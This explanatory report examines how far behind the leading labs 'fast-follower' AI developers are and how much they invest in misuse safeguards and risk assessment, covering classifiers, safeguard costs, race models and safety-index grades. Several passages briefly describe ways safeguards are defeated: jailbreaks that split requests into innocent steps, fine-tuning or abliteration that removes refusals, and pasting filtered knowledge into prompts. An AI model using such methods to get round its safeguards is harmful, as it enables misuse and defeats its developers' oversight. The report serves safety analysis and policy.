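# Fast-follower AI developers and their investment in misuse prevention and risk assessment

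## What is a fast follower, and what does preventing misuse involve?

In artificial intelligence, a fast follower is a developer whose best models reach a given level of capability some months after the leading companies' models. The term comes from business strategy, where it describes a firm that lets a rival open a market and then quickly enters with a similar product. Followers matter for safety because their models gain dangerous abilities along with useful ones. If a leading model can help someone break into a corporate network, a follower's model will probably be able to do the same within a year or so. Who can use that ability then depends partly on the follower's precautions.

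Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause serious harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Mistakes by a model, and models that act against their operators' wishes, are separate problems.

### Leaders and followers

The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. The leaders are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Followers trail them by months, up to about a year. They include Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" more broadly, for any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, which would make most followers frontier developers too.

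Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158, Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Claude Opus 4.7 156. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 each scored 150.

Meta is harder to place. Its Muse Spark of April 2026 scored 155, level with a Claude model two months older, and the margin of error was wide enough to include GPT-5.5's score. xAI's Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 when it came out in July 2025, less than three months after o3, but GPT-5 passed both a month later. There is little evidence on Mistral; Epoch lists its medium-sized model of August 2025 without a score. A later ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis puts Meta ahead of the Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's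 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between.

A developer can be a follower without releasing open weights, which means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Muse Spark and Grok 4 are available only through their makers' services, and Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed. OpenAI, a leader, released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same week as GPT-5, and it scored about nine index points lower. Followers and open-weight developers still overlap a lot, and most measurements of lag compare open models with closed ones.

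### How far behind?

Lag is the time between a leader's model reaching a level of capability and a follower's model matching it. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To account for error in the scores, Epoch recomputed the index many times on resampled benchmark results and treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the runs. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, since a model can pass it while scoring lower in 95% of the runs. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

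Even with exact scores, the measured lag would depend on which leading model is used for comparison, because a follower's model usually scores between two of them. Counting from the weaker, older model overstates the lag, while counting from the stronger, newer one understates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each group and compare the lines, but concedes that this hides sudden breaks in either trend. On a personal page, *How far behind is open-source AI*, yaroslavvb (2026) counts from the first closed model to score at least as high as the follower's, which favours the follower.

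The choice of tests matters at least as much. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, borrows a method from the scoring of school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On this method CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. The model's score was 800 against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, a gap that multiplies the odds of solving a given task more than tenfold.

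By DeepSeek's own figures, the same model matched systems that were only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which were not public. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On CAISI's unpublished software test, which no developer could have trained for, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and also found that the public ones understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Epoch lists this as a weakness of its own estimate and suggests that developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests.

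The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber offence alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, and had them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests through most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

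Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, has been assessed with several of these methods, including the one used in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Estimates of its lag range from about three months to nearly seven.

| Measured by | Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis's general index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
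| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI | Benchmarks across several fields | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

Newer measurements do not clearly show whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's July model above GLM-5.2 and well below the newest leading models, but did not express the gap in months. On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models between steps 28 and 29. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release, as six to seven months behind on cyber. That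 figure comes from a separate cyber index, which *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes. Epoch built the index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether models can write working exploits. The figure may differ from AISI's four months only because the tests differ. Tom's Hardware's own projection is that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and the leaders' defences against copying take effect.

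A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary for the best open-weight models, and it agrees with the range in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. I would not apply it to every follower, because these studies compare open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones, and so group Meta and xAI with the leaders. Leaders also sometimes hold back their strongest models, so a lag measured from public releases can understate their lead.

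### One dangerous request, two kinds of release

Suppose someone asks a model for help producing a dangerous pathogen. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on computers the developer controls and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes the protections its members use or are researching, and several of them apply to this request.

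Some safeguards apply before a request arrives. The developer may have filtered weapons-related material out of the training data to limit what the model learns about weapons, and may reserve certain capabilities for customers whose identity it has checked. If a harmful request reaches the model, the model should refuse. Developers train it to do so by showing it examples of harmful requests answered with polite refusals, and by rewarding answers that human or automated judges approve. This training changes the model's behavior but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a determined user can try a jailbreak, a way of wording the request that gets past the refusal, such as by splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

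Classifiers are meant to catch what refusals miss. A classifier is a separate model that flags or blocks dangerous requests or answers. One can screen a request before it reaches the main model, and another can block a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. A jailbreak then has to get the main model to produce a dangerous answer and get that answer past a classifier built to recognise it.

A flag can also lead to a review of the account. Reviewers can spot patterns that aren't visible in any single message, such as twenty routine questions about laboratory technique that together make up a protocol. The company can then ban the user or refer the case to the police. It can also fix the weakness that let the request through and, in the worst case, withdraw the model.

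If the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, most of these safeguards disappear. The developer has no account to review or ban, and no classifier runs unless the user installs one. AISI points out that the loss is permanent, because a developer cannot recall copies already on other people's machines.

The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, which users can alter. The Frontier Model Forum notes that training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo refusal training. CAISI mentions abliteration, a method of removing a model's tendency to refuse. Filtering the training data leaves a real gap in the model's knowledge, but a user can fill it by training the model further or by pasting the missing documents into the prompt.

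CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which come with the weights, from system-level safeguards, which the operator adds around the model. When it compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it ran the American models with their public system-level safeguards and GLM-5.2 without any, as a private user would run it. The results of such a comparison depend on how each model was released as well as how well it was trained.

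Many developers of open models also sell hosted access, and they can apply every layer of safeguards to that service. Safeguards on the hosted service do not restrict people who run the weights elsewhere. Followers that keep their models closed can also use every layer, but hosting a model does not guarantee that they do.

### Risk assessment

How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do and for whom. Risk assessment means finding this out, both before and after release. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process in which developers first assess a model's capabilities and then, if these cross a danger threshold, add safeguards and assess those too. Both stages require a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, what they might attempt, and what resources they would have.

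Capability testing starts with dangerous-capability evaluations, such as AISI's hacking tasks, which check whether a model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm. Testers need to turn off the outer safeguards, or a blocked answer will look like a lack of ability. CAISI did so when it measured the capabilities of the leading American models, and turned the safeguards back on when it tested how well they worked. Results can still be too low. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

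Uplift trials test whether a person could do more harm with a model's help, which a high score on an automated test does not prove. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a task with or without the model, then compare how far the two groups get. The task is usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. These trials need many participants and sometimes a laboratory, so they are slower and more expensive than automated tests.

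If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and asks experts to defeat them, a practice known as red-teaming. The experts may be employees, outside specialists or members of the public who compete for a reward. They test the safeguards individually to find weak ones, and also test them together because safeguards that work alone can fail when combined.

The last step is to decide whether to release the model and record the reasons. Many companies publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities they treat as dangerous and the steps they will take when a model has them. The company applies its framework to the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The same test results can justify a hosted release but rule out an open one, because the company can later tighten the safeguards on a hosted model or withdraw it.

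### What counts as investment

Investment in this work can mean spending, practice or results. Spending covers money, staff and computing power. Practice covers the tests a company runs, the safeguards it installs and the documents it publishes. Results are how well those safeguards withstand attacks.

Companies almost never publish their spending on safety, and their ordinary accounts give only a sense of their scale. CAISI reported that Z.ai, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but one cannot tell from that figure how much it spent on preventing misuse. Even within a company, safety spending can be hard to separate from other spending, since the engineers who train a model to refuse harmful requests may be the same people who train it to be helpful.

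Safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models show some of what companies do in practice. Brundage and colleagues warn that these documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. A company that publishes nothing may still have tested a good deal in private.

Outsiders can observe results most directly, at least for released models. They can send dangerous requests to a hosted model, or to an open one they have downloaded, and count how many it answers. CAISI treats its prompt-only tests of open models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them, because a real attacker could also alter the weights. Account review is nearly impossible to judge from outside.

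Inferring any one of these from another is risky. A poor test result may reflect a small budget, a technique that does not work however much is spent on it, or the decision to publish the weights. A follower could get decent protection cheaply by adopting a classifier built by someone else. If a company spends heavily on refusal training and then releases the weights, users can remove that safeguard with a few dozen training examples.

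## Why might a developer behind the frontier spend less on safety work?

A developer pays for some safety work once per model, however many people use it, and for the rest every time the model answers a request. Most published figures cover the cost per request, and they come from frontier developers.

### What safeguards cost to run

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives one of the few figures from inside a company in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that in some of Anthropic's models, the classifiers that block bioweapons answers account for close to 5% of the total cost of inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. He does not name the models or explain how he calculated the figure, and the passage goes on to argue for legislation.

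OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a free classifier model, reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. In safety reasoning, a model reads a request or an answer alongside a written policy and works out whether it breaks the policy. The figure is higher than Amodei's 5% but not comparable with it, because it is a peak and covers images, the Sora 2 video generator and self-harm as well as biology. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks in practice. It also saves compute by using small, fast classifiers to pick out content on risky subjects, so that the reasoning model reads only that content.

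Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that needed a lot of extra computing and refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version with one classifier for requests and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the updated version still needed 23.7% more computing and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these burdens made that version less practical to deploy.

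Their first improvement, a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question, stopped more jailbreaks but needed about 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one uses about a third as much compute and passes on only about a tenth of the traffic, so the pair uses 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute the large one would need to read everything. With a newer large classifier and other engineering, the total fell by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, which brought the reduction to a factor of 40.

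| Anthropic's design | Extra computing | Harmless queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| One classifier that reads both together | about 36% | |
| Small classifier first, then a large one | about 7% | |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | about 1% | 0.05% |

The 36% and 7% are calculated from ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report, and the other figures are Anthropic's own. The 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. A separate classifier costs the same to run whatever model it guards, so it raises the cost of running a cheap model by a larger percentage. If screening a batch of requests costs $1, it adds 5% to the cost when the model takes $20 to run on that batch, and 25% when the model takes $4. Followers that compete on price therefore have more to gain from probes than Anthropic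 does, and more to lose by using an older design.

In early 2025 a follower could reasonably have called classifiers expensive. That excuse is much weaker now.

### Fixed costs weigh most on small developers

Risk assessment costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. The developer has to write the threat models, build the test sets, hire biologists and security specialists, and run any uplift trials. Attacking the safeguards to test them also takes a lot of labour. Across the four designs in the table, red-teamers sent Anthropic's systems almost 1.7 million queries, and they spent more than 1,700 hours testing the last design alone. The developer has to repeat some of this work for each new model.

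None of these figures is in dollars or covers salaries, and there seems to be no reliable public count of safety staff at the followers. To see how much scale matters, suppose that a serious programme of threat modelling, testing and red-teaming costs $20 million a year, an invented figure. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so the programme would take 19% of it. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue in 2025 (a recent period scaled up to a full year) at over $20 billion, so the same programme would take less than 0.1%. As a share of revenue, the programme would cost Z.ai about 190 times as much.

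Running costs behave differently. If a company spends half its revenue on inference and 5% of that on classifiers, the classifiers take 2.5% of revenue at any size. The total safety bill as a share of revenue is

F/R + v × (I/R),

where F is the fixed programme, R is revenue, I is the inference bill and v is the share of that bill that goes on safeguards. With these numbers the total is about 21.5% for Z.ai and 2.6% for OpenAI. A company would need $2 billion in revenue before the fixed programme fell to 1% of it.

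The example is exaggerated in one respect, because a young company spends its investors' money as well as its revenue. Z.ai's research budget could be a fairer measure than its revenue. A small developer could also run a smaller safety programme, but only up to a point, because an incomplete threat model is not much use.

Fixed costs can't explain low spending at every follower. Meta and Alibaba earn far more than Z.ai, mostly from other businesses, so $20 million would be a small expense for them. If fixed costs were the main reason for a safety gap, these two should do clearly better on safety than Z.ai or Moonshot AI.

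How a company releases its models also affects the costs and benefits of safety work. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't pay for inference, so it pays nothing to run safeguards. It still needs the fixed-cost safety programme to know whether publishing is safe. But if the programme recommends better refusal training, the developer gets less for its money, because users can remove that training.

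### Who pays if safeguards are missing

A company saves money by skipping even a cheap safeguard, while most of the resulting harm falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Amodei fears that this will lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by removing its classifiers even though all would be better off if everyone kept them. He credits some other companies with installing classifiers, but says that others have not done so and that nothing requires any company to keep them.

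Suppose that running classifiers would cost each of two companies 5. A company without classifiers does expected damage of 4 to itself and 4 to the other, perhaps because an attack would turn the public against the whole industry.

| | The other company keeps its classifiers | The other company drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a company that keeps its own | 5 | 9 |
| Cost to a company that drops its own | 4 | 8 |

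Each company saves 1 by dropping classifiers, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them and lose 8 each, when they would have lost only 5 each if both had kept them. The table omits harm to the public, and including it would make the outcome look even worse.

The argument so far applies equally to leaders and followers. Followers have a stronger incentive to drop classifiers only if they have less to lose from an attack. An obscure company with few business customers might suffer damage of 1 where a famous one would suffer 4, in which case it would save 4 by dropping its classifiers. It may also justify dropping them on the grounds that an attacker could have used a stronger model anyway.

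### What race models predict

People often claim that competition makes the team behind cut corners. In several formal models of technology races, whether this happens depends on what the teams know and how close they are.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so each unit of safety a team adds reduces its score by one unit. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

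A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

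They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Take two such teams. If one trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(2e),

up to the maximum of 1. Both teams choose this level, since neither knows whether it is ahead.

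If each team knows only its own capability, c, its safety level, s, rises with that capability. For two teams, the solution is s = c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. A weak team is unlikely to win, so it loses little on average by making its AI more dangerous, while the extra speed still improves its chances. In this case, the team behind is always less safe, unless both teams are at maximum safety.

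Armstrong and colleagues show that when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams. They do not solve for the second-place team's safety, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) does, using a more general model that reduces to theirs when the highest score always wins. In that case, the follower's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's.

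The table shows all three solutions for two teams with enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.9. Each cell lists the leader's safety level first.

| What the teams know | Capabilities 0.8 and 0.4 | Capabilities 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Their own capability | 0.53 and 0.27 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.10 |

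The wide gap shows why the bottom row is stable. The leader's score is 0.8 − 0.8 and the follower's is 0.4 − 0.4, so both are zero and any cut in the follower's safety would put it ahead. If the follower lets the leader win, it receives 0.5 with probability 0.8, which is worth 0.4. If it cuts its safety slightly below 0.4 and wins, its AI works with a probability just under 0.4, and it receives slightly less than 0.4 on average, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader can't add safety, because the follower would then pass it.

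The model therefore predicts that both teams cut safety under competition, and that the follower cuts more as long as each team knows at least its own capability. With full information, though, the size of the gap can matter more than which team is ahead. The leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, while the follower that is 0.4 behind chooses 0.4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a developer with a lower score can still win. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. As it falls towards zero, both sides choose full safety, because cutting corners gives almost no advantage. They also change the assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model that only the winner's precautions matter, so that a careless loser does no harm. That assumption fits fast followers badly, because a follower's released model can help an attacker no matter who reached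 that capability first.

In a version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where the loser's safety also counts, both sides invest less in safety because each relies partly on the other's care. If neither side knows its capability, each side's safety is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), where γ is the winner's share of responsibility for overall safety and e is enmity. With equal responsibility (γ = 0.5) and enmity of 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so each side takes a quarter less care.

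A follower that can wait may cut fewer corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the technology until it catches up. It cuts corners only when it is a bitter rival and close enough to have a chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities makes a race safer, but the more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace.

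There is little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

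The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Players in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The result about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. That effect was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). A rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of choosing Unsafe rose by 80 to 90%. The experiment gives weak support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, and better support to the idea that people become reckless when their rivals do.

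The formal models of racing are an unreliable guide to misuse prevention. They assume a single prize, but a follower can sell a good model for years without ever taking the lead. They also assume that safety work slows a developer down. Testing before release does, since it can take weeks, but a classifier that adds 1% to the computing bill barely affects the launch date. If racing does make followers cut safety work, the damage would probably show first in rushed or missing risk assessments.

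### Ability is easier to copy than safeguards

A follower can get much of a leader's ability without the leader's help. One method is distillation, in which the follower sends the leader's model many questions about programming, mathematics or science and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Skills that show up in the answers carry over to the follower's model.

Most of a leading developer's safeguards don't show up in its model's answers, so a follower that trains on those answers won't copy them. A classifier leaves no trace in an ordinary answer, and users never see threat models, test sets or account reviews. Users do see refusals, so a follower could in principle copy those, but a developer collecting useful answers will probably throw refusals away.

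A follower can read how to build a probe like Cunningham and colleagues', but it has to train its own because the probe's formula suits the internal workings of one particular model. That training requires many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges.

The same imbalance exists without distillation. Training a model to write better software gives it some hacking ability as a by-product, but classifiers require separate work that someone must decide to pay for.

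A follower may also need safeguards before a cheaper design is published. Anthropic began running bioweapons classifiers in mid-2025, when its tests suggested that its models were getting close to a dangerous level, but it did not describe the design that adds 1% to computing costs until January 2026. A follower four to eight months behind would have reached the same level around the end of 2025 or soon after. If it got there before January, the best published design still added 23.7% to computing costs.

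### Less scrutiny, and customers to win

Companies take precautions partly because other people are watching. A leader's new model attracts journalists, government testers and independent researchers within days, and the company can lose large contracts after a serious failure. A small follower can expect less attention and may face fewer legal requirements. Amodei notes that California's and New York's transparency laws exempt companies with under $500 million in annual revenue. This reason does not apply to every follower either, since Meta and xAI are among the most closely watched companies in the world.

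A follower also has to win customers, often from a leader, and false refusals drive customers away. Out of 10 million harmless requests, an extra refusal rate of 0.38% means 38,000 more refusals, compared with 5,000 at 0.05%. People who work close to the forbidden subjects, such as virologists and security researchers, probably meet these refusals most, so answering them more freely is a selling point. A follower without the staff to tune its classifiers would have to block either too much or too little, and only blocking too much loses customers.

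### Why a follower might do as much for less

Arriving later also has advantages for safety work. A leader meets a new danger before anyone has described it and has to work out from scratch which abilities matter and how to test for them. Once it publishes a warning that its models are approaching a dangerous level, every follower has several months' notice. OpenAI checks its models heavily at launch partly because it does not yet know the risks. A follower could start from whatever findings leaders have published.

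Followers can also reuse methods and software. Cunningham and colleagues explain their classifier designs in detail, and Amodei suggests it may make sense for companies to share improvements that make classifiers more efficient. OpenAI worked with ROOST, a non-profit, to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of its own policy-based checking that anyone may download, alter and use commercially. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST with $27 million to build shared safety tools, so that smaller platforms don't have to start from scratch.

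Free tools such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard save a follower the cost of training a classifier, but not all the fixed costs of a safety programme. Someone still has to write the policy that the tool applies, and writing a good policy on pathogens requires people who know which laboratory steps are dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run on all content.

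Cheaper safeguards save companies money and also give them more reason to keep the safeguards. In the earlier example, each company dropped its classifiers because they cost 5, while the damage to the company from dropping them was only 4. If the classifiers cost 1, each company would keep them out of self-interest, without any agreement or law. Only a company that expected to lose almost nothing from an attack would still drop them.

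Business customers also give a developer a reason to invest in safety, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't want the product to embarrass it. But these customers mostly want protection from more common, less serious problems than catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's examples of policies that a customer might write are about cheating in video games and fake product reviews. A bank that buys access to a model has good reason to ask about leaked data and abusive answers, but little reason of its own to pay for a bioweapons classifier. Still, meeting this demand may give a follower systems for screening traffic, which it could extend to rarer and worse dangers at modest extra cost.

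Leaders also have reasons to cut back on safety work. The first company to offer a new ability can win customers and investors before anyone else has a comparable product, and an extra month of testing may let a rival release first. Likewise, in the race models with full information, a leader whose lead is shrinking cuts its safety along with the follower. A follower that has given up on being first could take the extra month to test.

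Most followers, however, have rivals close to their own level. In Epoch AI's index of May 2026, Moonshot's best model was only two points ahead of Alibaba's and Z.ai's. A month's delay might make little difference to Moonshot's standing against OpenAI but still let Alibaba or Z.ai overtake it.

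## Do followers assess and disclose risks less thoroughly?

Followers may have reasons to do less safety work, but that doesn't show that they do less. The broadest public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades three leaders and six followers. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models. They relied mainly on published documents and also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain results into an overall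 score on which an F is worth 0, a D 1, a C 2 and an A 4.

The risk assessment and safety framework domains deal most directly with misuse prevention. The first covers the tests a company has run on its current best model, and the second covers its published policy. The other four domains include whistleblowing, military contracts and plans for controlling future superhuman systems. The last column below averages the risk assessment and safety framework grades.

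| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Average of the two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | 2.30 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | 2.15 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | 1.50 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | 0.35 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | 0.35 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0 |

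Every leader scored higher than every follower, both overall and in these two domains. The followers also differ a lot from one another. Meta is 0.99 points ahead of Mistral, a larger gap than the 0.69 points between Meta and Google DeepMind.

xAI's overall rank is a poor measure of its misuse prevention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. But xAI ranks second among the followers in the two most relevant domains. Failing grades in other domains, including current harms, lowered its overall rank. For current harms, reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexualised images of minors.

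The leaders' grades aren't good either. The experts graded against fixed descriptions, so a company could not earn a C just by doing better than its rivals. In risk assessment, a C means partial testing with little outside input, a D means fragmented testing, and an F means no credible assessment. The gap is therefore between companies that assess some of their risks and companies that have shown little or no assessment.

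### What each company published about its best model

The index's appendix lists the evidence that the experts saw for one model per company.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry tests | Cyber tests | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | Detailed | AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Detailed | Detailed | Five organisations, including AISI and CAISI |
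| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | Detailed | Three organisations |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Detailed | Detailed | Eight organisations |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Brief | Two benchmarks | None named |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, not part of a risk assessment | None, by its own account |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None found | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None found | None found | None found |
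| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None found | None found | None found |

Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Opus 4.7 are an example of a detailed assessment. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed whether the model could help someone make a known weapon. Anthropic also gave it long virology tasks and tested whether it could help someone get around the screening of DNA orders. The experts found that the model was good at combining published research but weak at anything new, and that it overstated how likely proposed laboratory steps were to work. Anthropic concluded that it could not confidently rule out serious help with known weapons, so it kept its stronger safeguards on.

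Meta comes closest to this among the followers. It tested Muse Spark's knowledge of dangerous science and its ability to diagnose failed laboratory work and carry out scientific tasks using specialised biology software. It concluded that, without safeguards, the model met the "high risk" threshold for biology and chemistry in Meta's own framework. Meta judged that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and it released the model. It had little to gain commercially from announcing that its model had crossed this threshold, which suggests that the tests were more than a formality.

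On some points Meta did more than a leading developer. It named eight outside organisations that worked on Muse Spark, while the appendix lists only AISI for Claude Opus 4.7. Four of the eight did biosecurity work that included advice on threat models and test design, so not all of them were independent testers. Meta's outside testing also finished before its employees began using the model widely, whereas OpenAI's finished after its employees had begun doing so. If a model is dangerous, late testing leaves the company's staff exposed to the danger or able to misuse the model.

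xAI's model card, the document that describes a model at release, covers less. For biology and chemistry, xAI tested Grok 4.1 on general knowledge, faulty laboratory protocols, scientific papers, gene cloning and chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. For cyber, it ran two benchmarks and reported that Grok was well below human experts. The passages that the appendix cites fill about three pages of xAI's card and more than fifty pages of Meta's report. Page counts are a crude measure, but xAI's card also leaves out basic things. It does not give the model a risk level, so a reader can't see how the results affected the decision to release it.

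The scores themselves are hard to interpret without knowing how hard the testers tried. Testers can give a model tools, let it make many attempts, or use a version without the training that makes it refuse. They call this elicitation. Suppose a model solves a hacking task one time in ten. Its chance of succeeding on a single attempt is 10%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts is

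1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

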